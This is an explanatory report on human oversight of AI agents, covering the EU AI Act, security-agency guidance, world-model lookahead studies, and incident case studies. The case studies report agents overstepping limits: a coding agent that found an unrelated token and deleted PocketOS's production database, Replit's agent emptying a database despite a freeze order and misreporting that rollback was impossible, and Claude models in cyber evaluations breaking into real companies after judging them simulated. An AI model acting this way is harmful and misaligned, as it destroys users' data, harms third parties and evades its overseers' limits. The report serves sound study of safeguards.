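Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Mylonas and colleagues note that these systems include safety components used in managing and operating the electricity supply. Software that disconnects customers to prevent a wider blackout would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether an assistant that only answers questions would.

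*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

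Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action of a grid controller. It requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. An agent that acts within operating limits under a human override could therefore comply, if the override works in time. The safe-state requirement can be hard to meet, because stopping a controller halfway through a series of switching operations may leave the grid worse off than letting it finish, so the provider has to work out in advance what a safe stop is.

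The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they examine how hard a duty of awareness is to enforce. The evidence above supports them. Anthropic's testers got worse as the number of prompts grew, and making them aware of the bias is unlikely to fix that. At Yokkaichi the operators had a stop button but weren't sure they were allowed to press it, a problem only their employer could solve.

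These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery.

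### What the security agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate is more practical than Article 14 but voluntary. It covers operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies want operators and engineers involved in critical decisions, and say that humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety.

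Where an AI actively updates a plant's control logic, the agencies advise owners to bring in a person when a reading crosses a safety threshold, a second sensor gives reason for doubt or the plant changes state, rather than for every action. This uses operators' attention better than a steady stream of prompts, because each interruption has a reason. The agencies also warn that false alarms add to operators' mental load and can lead to further mistakes.

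Much of the remaining advice covers running the plant without the AI. Owners should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. Testing should begin on dedicated equipment, then move to realistic hardware outside production, and finally to the plant itself. The log should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that nobody mistakes them for an operator's.

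The agencies say human involvement improves safety and reliability, but they give no figures for how often operators catch an AI's errors, which is the main gap in their guidance. They also don't suggest how many decisions one person can review properly in a shift. An owner could follow the guidance closely and still create an approval step where tired staff approve nearly everything.

The agencies also prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in. The grid prototype fits this well because it works on its own copy of the measurements. A version that could open breakers would need a path back into the control network, which would be a much bigger change than adding a tenth tool. The owner would need to test the approval gate with real operators before making that change.

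## Software agents that simulate an action before taking it

The Greek grid assistant can simulate a line failure because engineers have equations for power flow. No such equations exist for websites, so an agent that books flights or edits spreadsheets usually simulates its actions with a world model built from a language model.

*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents can't rely on trial and error to explore software, even though software is digital and mostly behaves the same way each time. Each click takes time, undo works only for some actions, and one early mistake can spoil a document that takes many more steps to finish.

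### One decision, step by step

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that make predictions in text, describe how lookahead usually works in these agents:

1. The agent proposes a few possible actions.
2. The world model predicts the result of each one, sometimes for several steps ahead.
3. A judge, often the same language model with different instructions, scores the predicted results.
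4. The agent executes the action with the best score, reads the real result and starts again.

In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The airline's page has two buttons, "Change date" and "Cancel and rebook". The world model predicts that clicking the first will open a page with a €60 fee, which the agent must still confirm. It predicts that clicking the second will immediately cancel the ticket and refund €300, and that a new Thursday ticket will cost €320.

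| Action | Predicted cost | Cost if there is no refund | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change date | €60 | €60 | Yes, until it confirms |
| Cancel and rebook | €20 | €320 | No |

A judge that uses only the predicted cost will choose to cancel. Cancelling saves €40 if the ticket is refundable and loses €260 if it isn't, so it is cheaper on average only if the refund prediction is wrong less than about 13 per cent of the time (40 ÷ 300).

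Language models may not be that reliable at predicting what an action will do. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, gave three models a web page, an action and two possible next pages. The models picked the wrong page 14 to 23 per cent of the time. The researchers made the test harder by choosing a wrong page that closely resembled the right one, but a real agent has to predict the next page without being given options.

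Clicking "Change date" also lets the agent see the real fee on the next page, where it can still back out. A sensible rule is to try the reversible action first, and to ask the traveller before taking the irreversible one, however good its predicted result looks.

### Choosing an action or vetoing one

In the flight example, the agent uses the predictions to choose which button to click. A world model can also help veto actions. The agent first picks an action as usual, the world model predicts the result, and a judge then allows or blocks the action. Li and colleagues call the world model a "simulator" in the first role and a "verifier" in the second.

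The difference between using predictions to choose an action and using them to veto one matters most when the world model is too optimistic. If its predictions drive the choice, the agent tends to pick actions the model overrates, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. With a veto, the same error does harm only if the agent has already chosen a bad action. A veto can also count as a guardrail if it runs separately from the agent. If one language model proposes the action, predicts the result and judges it, a single false assumption can affect all three steps.

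Some designs combine the two roles. Li and colleagues describe a system that predicts test reports for several software patches and runs the slow, real tests only on the most promising one. Another system, WAC, has the agent generate new proposals when its judge has little confidence in any of the first ones. WAC did better than ranking alone on a set of web tasks, but each retry gives a faulty check another chance to pass a bad action, as with Vyas and Mercangöz's validator.

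Designs also differ in how much the agent executes before it checks the real system again. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes an agent that simulates a whole sequence of tool calls, revises it using the predicted replies and then executes the final plan. The research agents in *Seer* (2026) add only the real replies to executed actions to the history they use to plan the next step. This is safer where actions can do damage, because the agent doesn't base later calls on a wrong prediction about an earlier one.

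### From WebDreamer to predicted screens

Gu and colleagues introduced WebDreamer in 2024, and Mei and colleagues credit it with pioneering this use of language models. WebDreamer needed no special training. It prompted a language model to describe what each candidate click would do, and a language-model judge scored the descriptions. According to Li and colleagues, WebDreamer's results got worse as it looked further ahead.

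R-WoM tries to correct one cause of this, which is that a language model may know roughly how spreadsheets work without knowing where to find a menu in a particular program. When Mei and colleagues asked three models to plan whole tasks, 50 to 65 per cent of the plans matched the correct procedure. With a relevant tutorial, 85 to 95 per cent did.

R-WoM therefore searches for tutorials about the task and gives them to the world model, which predicts several steps ahead for each candidate action. The judge ranks the predicted outcomes, because separate scores often fail to distinguish between plausible options. To save computing time, the agent proposes several actions only when it is uncertain about the next action.

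Mei and colleagues tested R-WoM on 87 desktop tasks and 113 web tasks for which tutorials were available. These are the success rates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the three models in the main test:

| Method | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| No lookahead, but the agent gets tutorials | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| WebDreamer | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| R-WoM | 38.5% | 34.6% |

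R-WoM also came first with the other two models. Its success rate peaked when it looked about three steps ahead and then fell, while WebDreamer's began to fall after two, as one would expect if errors compound. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from simulation, because only R-WoM had a judge that could read the tutorials.

Guan and colleagues, several of whom work for Microsoft, built a world model for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that predicts the next screen as a picture. The model first describes in writing what will change, then edits the current screenshot to match. In one example, an agent had to add a password to an Excel workbook and was considering several clicks. Of these, only "Protect Workbook" led towards the goal in the predicted screens.

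The pictures improved the task scores of all four agents tested, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. When the agents also received the written description, all four did worse than with the picture alone, and two did worse than with no world model at all. Guan and colleagues suggest that the text and the picture sometimes contradicted each other, and the agents had no good way to choose between them.

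### Agents that ignore the simulator or misread it

When lookahead helps so little, the problem could lie in either the world model or the agent using it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving agents an exact copy of the environment as their simulator.

Nine models attempted four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a simulated robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each model did the tasks once without a simulator and once with the option of using one.

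| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | Over 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
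| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average with the simulator, by one or two points. GPT-5's largest gain was on the frozen lake task, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent, but it lost three points in the 3D scenes. Six of the other seven models got worse. Qian and colleagues report a loss of up to 5 per cent in their abstract, but Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator in almost every task, lost eight points.

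The nine models also answered four sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures, mostly on how objects are arranged in space. Here the simulator was a video generator that produced imagined scenes, some of which had visible flaws. Five models used it for fewer than 1 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. No model's average accuracy changed by more than one point.

In a third version of the interactive tasks, the agents had to simulate each action before taking it. Average success fell further on every task. The step limit may explain part of this fall. In the published procedure, simulated steps count towards the limit, so an agent that simulates every move can make only half as many real moves. A deployed agent would not necessarily have such a limit.

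Qian and colleagues blame the way the agents used the simulator. By their count, agents misused about 15 per cent of its predictions. Agents simulated at the wrong moments, misunderstood the results or failed to act on them, and some kept replanning without making progress. In the picture questions, agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess, and if the guess was wrong, the simulated scene could make it look right. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several rival guesses instead. They used GPT-4o to help sort the cases into these categories, so their diagnosis is less certain than the success rates.

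An accurate simulator is no help to an agent that doesn't consult it or misreads the result. BCOOLER avoids this problem because its software simulates every candidate action and uses a fixed formula to compare the predictions. A buyer of a language-model agent should ask how often it runs a simulation and how often the prediction changes what it does, because a simulation that almost never changes the agent's action provides almost no protection.

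### Whether newer models do better

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran a similar test with newer models on desktop software. At each step, the agent proposed three actions and a judge chose one. In the most informative version, the researchers saved the state of the virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and carried out each action for real, taking a screenshot and resetting the machine after each one. This let the judge see what each action would do.

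The newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, had these success rates on 360 everyday tasks and 169 tasks in scientific software. The ranges cover results from looking one, two or three steps ahead.

| What the agent and judge receive | Everyday tasks | Scientific software |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tutorials nor predictions | 65.1% | 30.4% |
| Tutorials | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| Tutorials and predictions in text | 70.2–71.7% | 42.6–44.8% |
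| Tutorials and real future screenshots | 70.1–72.3% | 49.1–49.9% |

The tutorials helped a lot, but the real screenshots added at most 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. Text predictions from a re-implementation of R-WoM did no better than tutorials alone on everyday tasks and did worse on scientific software, so much of the gain that Mei and colleagues reported probably came from the tutorials.

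Without tutorials, real screenshots were more useful. An older model, Qwen3-VL-32B, gained three to four points when its judge looked two steps ahead, but hardly any when it looked only one step ahead.

Nguyen and colleagues used another AI model to sort 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had real screenshots. The most common problem was that the agent treated the task as finished when it wasn't. The second most common was that the judge failed to identify from the screenshots which action made progress, and often repeated one that had already failed.

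Accurate previews at least did little harm here, unlike in Qian and colleagues' tests. Better models may explain this, but the set-up also differed. Here the software ran every preview automatically, and the judge compared several actions side by side. Neither study tested Claude or Gemini as the agent. Nguyen and colleagues add that larger models, or judges trained to reason about future states, might make better use of the previews.

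All these studies measure how many tasks the agents complete. A preview that stopped one destructive click in a thousand would hardly change that figure, but it could be well worth having. To measure this benefit, researchers would need to include tempting but irreversible actions in the tasks and count how often the agent avoids them.

### What a text prediction can't know about a machine

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent checks a command meant to delete old build files. The command finds the project folder through a variable, a named setting whose value can differ between machines. GitHub's automated build service normally sets this variable, so the world model predicts that the command will clear the right folder. On the agent's machine, however, the variable is empty, so the command deletes the contents of a folder of essential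 system programs.

The text of the command is the same on both machines, so the world model cannot detect the problem from the text alone. It also needs the variable's value on that machine. It may also lack information about software released after its training. A program's running time depends on the processor, memory and network, and when several processes run at once, the result can depend on which finishes first. Imgrund and colleagues consider some of these gaps fundamental and also show that attackers can mislead such checks.

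The agent can fill some of the gaps by checking the machine before it acts. Displaying the variable's value would have shown that it was empty, without changing anything on the machine.

### When to run the action on a copy

A sandbox is an environment in which a command really runs but can't affect anything outside. If the agent had first run the clean-up command in a copy of its machine, the copy would have lost its system programs and the real machine would have been unharmed. Imgrund and colleagues describe virtual machines as more reliable than world models, though less flexible. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1 per cent of the previewed results for completed tasks differed from what later happened, mostly because a web page's colours or adverts had changed.

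The copy has to match the real machine in the details that affect what a command does. A standard sandbox in which someone had already set the variable would have made the command look safe. Similarly, a command can pass in a staging environment (a copy of a software system used to test changes before they reach production) and still do damage in production if the two have different settings or data.

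Some actions also involve systems that the owner can't copy. The traveller's agent can't copy the airline's booking system, and if its sandbox is connected to the real one, the cancellation will be real. In such cases, a world model may be the only way to preview the action.

Simulating every action would be slow. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents handle simple steps directly and simulate when they need to compare sequences of actions or check that a plan obeys the rules of its environment. An owner should also consider whether the agent can undo the action.

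| Action | Check before it runs |
|---|---|
| Reversible, such as opening a menu | None, or a world model if the agent is unsure |
| Irreversible, on a system the owner can copy | A trial run on an up-to-date copy |
| Irreversible, on someone else's system | A world model's prediction, then an approval gate |

After a trial run, ordinary code should check the result wherever possible. For the clean-up command, a short program could list every file that disappeared from the copy, much as infrastructure preview tools list what a change would destroy. It could then block the command if any of those files were outside the project folder. This check would work even if the agent looked at the damaged copy and concluded the task had gone well.

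## The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production data

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working in PocketOS's staging environment deleted the company's production database. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew the data was recoverable. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, replied the following week in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

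The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) notes that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The story therefore comes mostly from Crane and Railway, who both had reasons to blame someone else, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure.

### What the agent did

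According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch (a password or key was not the one the system expected). It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may give commands. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent sent one command, and Railway deleted the production volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

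When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. If that account is true, the agent made the same kind of error as a world model that predicts a command's effect without knowing how the machine is set up. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from its training data and the conversation, and may produce what the user seems to want to hear. The command is better evidence, because Crane and Abdelwahab both published it. Neither explains how an agent working in staging got the production volume's identifier.

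Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, without asking for confirmation or allowing time to restore them. Since August 2025, people who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page where they manage their services, had been able to restore it within 48 hours (Railway, 2025).

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday people arrived to collect cars and his customers had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

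Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told the press that this took 30 minutes once they were in contact, as Good Morning America (2026) reports. The outage lasted much longer. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

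### Where the accounts differ

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token has full power over the account | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access |
| The backups | Deleted along with the volume | Off-site copies survived, but backups looked unavailable in the dashboard |
| The main fault | An API that deletes production data without asking | An agent that used an old route around the existing protections |

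Each side is partly right about the token. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project. This scope limits where a token works but not what it can do there. Only OAuth, a system for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, lets the user grant particular permissions. So Crane could have created a narrower token, but not an ordinary one limited to changing domains. The domains probably belonged to the production service, in which case even the narrowest token would have covered the environment that held the database.

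Crane is also right about the backups that customers could use. Before the incident, Railway's documentation included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A customer had raised the problem earlier in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny), worried about wiping production by mistake. Railway restored PocketOS's data from separate "disaster backups", which it keeps off-site in case a data centre fails. Crane didn't know about these backups and depended on Railway's staff to restore them.

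### An unsafe choice or a missing limit

The agent went far beyond its task when it searched unrelated files for a key, used it for something the key's owner had never intended, and ran a command it could not undo. It could have reported the mismatch and waited instead.

The agent also had written rules, and those it quoted to Crane included one against guessing and one against running destructive git commands the user had not requested. Git tracks versions of code, so the second rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, but a careful programmer would have understood its purpose.

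The evidence that the surrounding system failed is just as strong, and it doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote afterwards. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a similar mistake that a Railway customer made eleven days earlier. Two volumes were in conflict, and the customer used the same API command to delete one, which turned out to hold the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the deletion was permanent. The reply did not mention disaster backups.

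That case weakens Abdelwahab's argument that agents lack a human sense of how much damage a command can do. The customer presumably had that sense and still chose the wrong volume. The case also shows that at least one Railway employee knew about the gap before the agent found it.

Many people blamed Crane himself, as the title of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), suggests. They argued that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. But an agent that can read a file can use any key in it, so its real access includes every credential it can reach. PocketOS had also kept no recent backup outside Railway.

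Cursor's own protections are harder to judge because Crane doesn't say which mode he used. He cites documentation that promises guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Agent did remove file without confirmation* says that the default mode doesn't ask the user to approve each command and relies on a sandbox that restricts file and network access. If Crane used the default mode, the network restrictions might have blocked the call to Railway, depending on which addresses they allowed.

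Both explanations are true, but the missing limits are the more useful one for an owner, who can test whether a token can delete a volume but cannot test every choice an agent might make. The agent's behaviour still affects which limits will work, because a rule such as "use only the staging key" does not stop an agent that looks for another key.

In July 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had also destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

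### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, whose platform writes and hosts software. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran a command that emptied his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked.

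Replit's agent didn't have to search for a key, because it was already working on the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised an easier way to restore backups and a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

Separating the databases addresses the main fault in Lemkin's case, but PocketOS already had separate environments, and the agent crossed between them with a token that worked in both. In both incidents, the data was at first wrongly reported as lost, so an owner should ask the hosting company what copies exist before restoring an old backup over a database or telling customers that their records are gone.

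### Permissions that would have changed the outcome

**Separate credentials for staging and production** would have prevented the deletion if the agent had been able to reach only the staging key, because Railway would have refused that key for any command aimed at production. The production key has to be somewhere the agent can't read, such as a separate deployment service. Storing the keys in separate files on the same laptop would have made little difference to an agent that searched the files.

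A token limited to the access its task needed, which was editing domains, would have stopped the deletion wherever the agent found it. Railway's ordinary tokens couldn't be limited this way, so Crane could not have fixed the problem by choosing a different one. He could have written a small program that held the real token and passed only domain changes to the API. That is a lot to ask of a small company, and Railway is better placed to build it once for everyone.

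**Short-lived permissions.** Railway describes the token as long-lived. If it had expired an hour after Crane finished editing his domains, it would probably have been useless to the agent. Expiry does not help while a token is valid, though, and the agent needed only nine seconds to do its damage. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens for projects that the user selects, and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The claim is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS ignored the tools designed for it and called the API directly, and any long-lived token left on the machine would still allow that.

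Within a week, Railway began delaying deletions made through its API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted this way would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. In a separate post, Abdelwahab shows that the software marks a volume with a calculated deletion time instead of deleting it straight away. With this delay, the database would probably still have gone offline that Friday, but Crane could have restored it himself within minutes.

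The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a little-used volume at four on a Friday afternoon and staff return at nine on Monday, 65 hours have passed. The delay also protects only against the deletion of a volume. The docrocket-mad thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes how a customer lost a company's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database, which an agent with the database password could also run. The volume was intact, so Railway had no deletion to undo, and according to the pinned reply, the safeguards in the PocketOS case did not apply.

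**Backups the agent cannot reach** would not have prevented the deletion, but they saved the data. PocketOS could have had its own by paying for storage with a different company and having a separate service copy the database there every night. The service would hold the key to that storage, keeping it off the agent's machine. Crane would then have lost at most a day of bookings and could have restored the rest on Friday. In its later documentation, Railway still advises customers to make such copies because its volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume.

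Of these five, a small company should probably start with the backup, because it is cheap and works whichever mistake the agent makes. The owner does need to practise restoring it, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Crane also wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. Requiring someone to type the volume's name would not be enough, because an agent could do that too. A message to Crane's phone would probably have prevented this deletion, because a request to delete a production volume during a staging task would have stood out. Confirmation messages would work less well for an agent that sent many a day, because Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous requests.

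### Previewing a change with plan and apply

The agent didn't know that the volume belonged to production, and a preview could have shown this. Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that engineers use to change servers, networks and databases, includes such a preview in its workflow.

Engineers using Terraform write files that describe the infrastructure they want. Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of everything it manages. The "plan" step reads the current settings of those resources from the cloud provider, compares them with the files, and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Terraform can save this list as a plan file. After a person reviews the list, the "apply" step carries out only the saved plan. Terraform will not apply the saved plan if the recorded state has changed since the plan was made.

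In an invented example, a car rental company asks an agent to encrypt its production database. The database provider can encrypt a database only when creating it.

1. The agent changes one setting in the files from "false" to "true" and runs the plan step. The recorded state is at version 41.
2. The plan lists one resource to add and one to destroy. To encrypt the database, Terraform would delete it and create an empty one.
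3. The reviewer sees "destroy" next to the production database and rejects the plan.
4. The agent writes a new version that creates an encrypted database from a snapshot of the old one and leaves the old one running. The plan now lists one to add and none to destroy, and the reviewer approves it.
5. Before the agent applies the plan, a colleague uses Terraform to change a firewall. The state moves to version 42, so Terraform rejects the approved plan as stale. The agent has to make a new plan, and the reviewer has to approve that one.

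The preview showed that a one-word change in the files would have deleted the whole database. The refusal in the last step also solves part of the stale-state problem that affects the water utility's pump schedules, because an approval applies only to one plan made against one recorded state.

The preview still leaves a lot out. It would list one database to destroy whether it was empty or held three months of reservations, and it wouldn't show that a provider deletes the backups along with the storage. Under the approved plan, bookings made after the snapshot go only into the old database. If the company takes the snapshot at two o'clock and switches over at four, the new database will be missing two hours of bookings, and nothing in the plan shows this.

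The staleness check also misses changes made outside Terraform. If the colleague changes the firewall through the provider's web page, Terraform's record stays at version 41, so Terraform accepts the saved plan even though the real system has changed.

Terraform has a setting that rejects any plan to destroy a particular resource. But the setting is part of that resource's description in the configuration files, so an agent that deletes the whole description also removes the protection. A deletion lock at the cloud provider is safer, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to switch it off.

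A preview controls only the changes that go through it. Railway has a similar feature called staged changes, which lists changes that take effect only when the user clicks "Deploy". For example, when a customer turns off one of Railway's recovery features, Railway stages the deletion of the archive, and the customer can remove that step before deploying. The agent at PocketOS sent its command straight to the API, so the command was never staged.

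The owner can close this route by splitting the credentials. The agent gets a key that can read settings and make plans, but not change anything. A separate service holds the key that can make changes, and it runs only saved plans that a person has approved. An agent that bypasses the preview then has no key for making changes. This takes more work to set up than a token in a file, and it slows down every small change, so a company may reasonably exempt its staging environment.

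### What Singapore recommends

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, three months before the PocketOS incident. Under this voluntary framework, organisations should limit the risks before they deploy an agent, keep people accountable for it, build in technical controls, and give users the information they need to use it responsibly.

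The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, so that the organisation can control its permissions and trace its actions. Under that advice, the agent at PocketOS would have had its own staging credential, and anyone reading Railway's logs could have told its command from one of Crane's. The advice is harder to follow when a supplier's tokens can't be limited by type of action, so a buyer should check whether they can be before connecting an agent.

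The framework recommends human checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, rather than for every action. It also suggests involving a person when an agent behaves unusually, such as by trying to access a system outside its task. The second trigger is more valuable here because the agent searched for a token before it deleted the data. An alert at that point would have reached Crane while the database still existed.

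The framework advises organisations to keep approval requests short and easy to understand, train reviewers, and audit whether the oversight works, so that approval is more than a formality. These recommendations are sensible, but they leave enforcement to the organisation. A company could write "a person must approve all deletions" in its policy and in the agent's instructions, and still have an API that deletes a volume for anyone with a token. The company can check for this by creating an empty test volume, giving an engineer the agent's credentials, and asking the engineer to try to delete the volume without approval.

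## The Claude models that took real companies for part of a simulated test

The agent at PocketOS guessed that its command would affect only staging. In the tests that Anthropic disclosed three months later, the error was in the models' instructions, which described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the company's first account. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". They measure a model's hacking ability before its release, so the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions. An outside company, Irregular, built the practice networks,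 which had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs hit the same company. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

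Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That doesn't show how often a model attacks a real system when it can, because the total includes every run in which a model might have had internet access, including any in which it had none.

### What each model did with the evidence

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company when it found a real one with nearly the same name. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and in two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real never made it stop. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

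Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later again concluded that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates and took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that they were staged. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. One of those systems leaked a security company's credentials, which the model then used.

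The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down. It looked for the target elsewhere, tested whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that it was in a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped after concluding that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

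In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the recorded runs, often after editing what they saw. The research model, restarted from the point where it had recognised the real company, stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still be going after 100 actions in 57 per cent of cases. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might never stop.

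The edited reruns show what influenced each model:

| Model | Change before the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's system in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |
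| Mythos 5 | More evidence that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went outside the test about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated one |
| Research model | The company's details made to look fake | Never stopped |
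| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | Always stopped |

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered much more than reality. Mythos 5 could state that its target might be real and carry on regardless.

### Why "this is a simulation" removes a reason for caution

Breaking into a practice machine harms nobody, and in these exercises the tester has asked the model to do it. If the network actually connects to the real internet, the same command is a crime against someone outside the test. If a model limits its actions only when it believes its surroundings are real, that limit fails when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

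The prompt also makes later evidence less likely to convince the model that a target is real. Suppose a model starts with even odds that a target is real, then sees a certificate that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation (the figures are invented). The probability that the target is real rises to 91 per cent. If the prompt has already lowered the starting probability to 1 per cent, the same certificate raises it to only 9 per cent. Test designers also weaken the evidence itself by deliberately adding realistic details, so a model that reasons well could still be wrong.

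But even a 9 per cent chance of attacking a real company is a good reason to stop. When researchers paused a copy of the Mythos 5 run and asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 per cent. They asked why it was going ahead anyway, and it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent.

The false prompt can't explain everything that Mythos 5 did. Separate copies of the model, shown each result from the run on its own, judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model clearly made that judgement after only 1 per cent of its actions. Some of that gap may come from the prompt, which the copies had not read. But when researchers asked at different points in the run whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers in which it said they might fell from about 88 per cent, shortly after it chose its plan, to about 15 per cent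 some 180 actions later, even though the prompt had not changed and the evidence for a real internet was growing.

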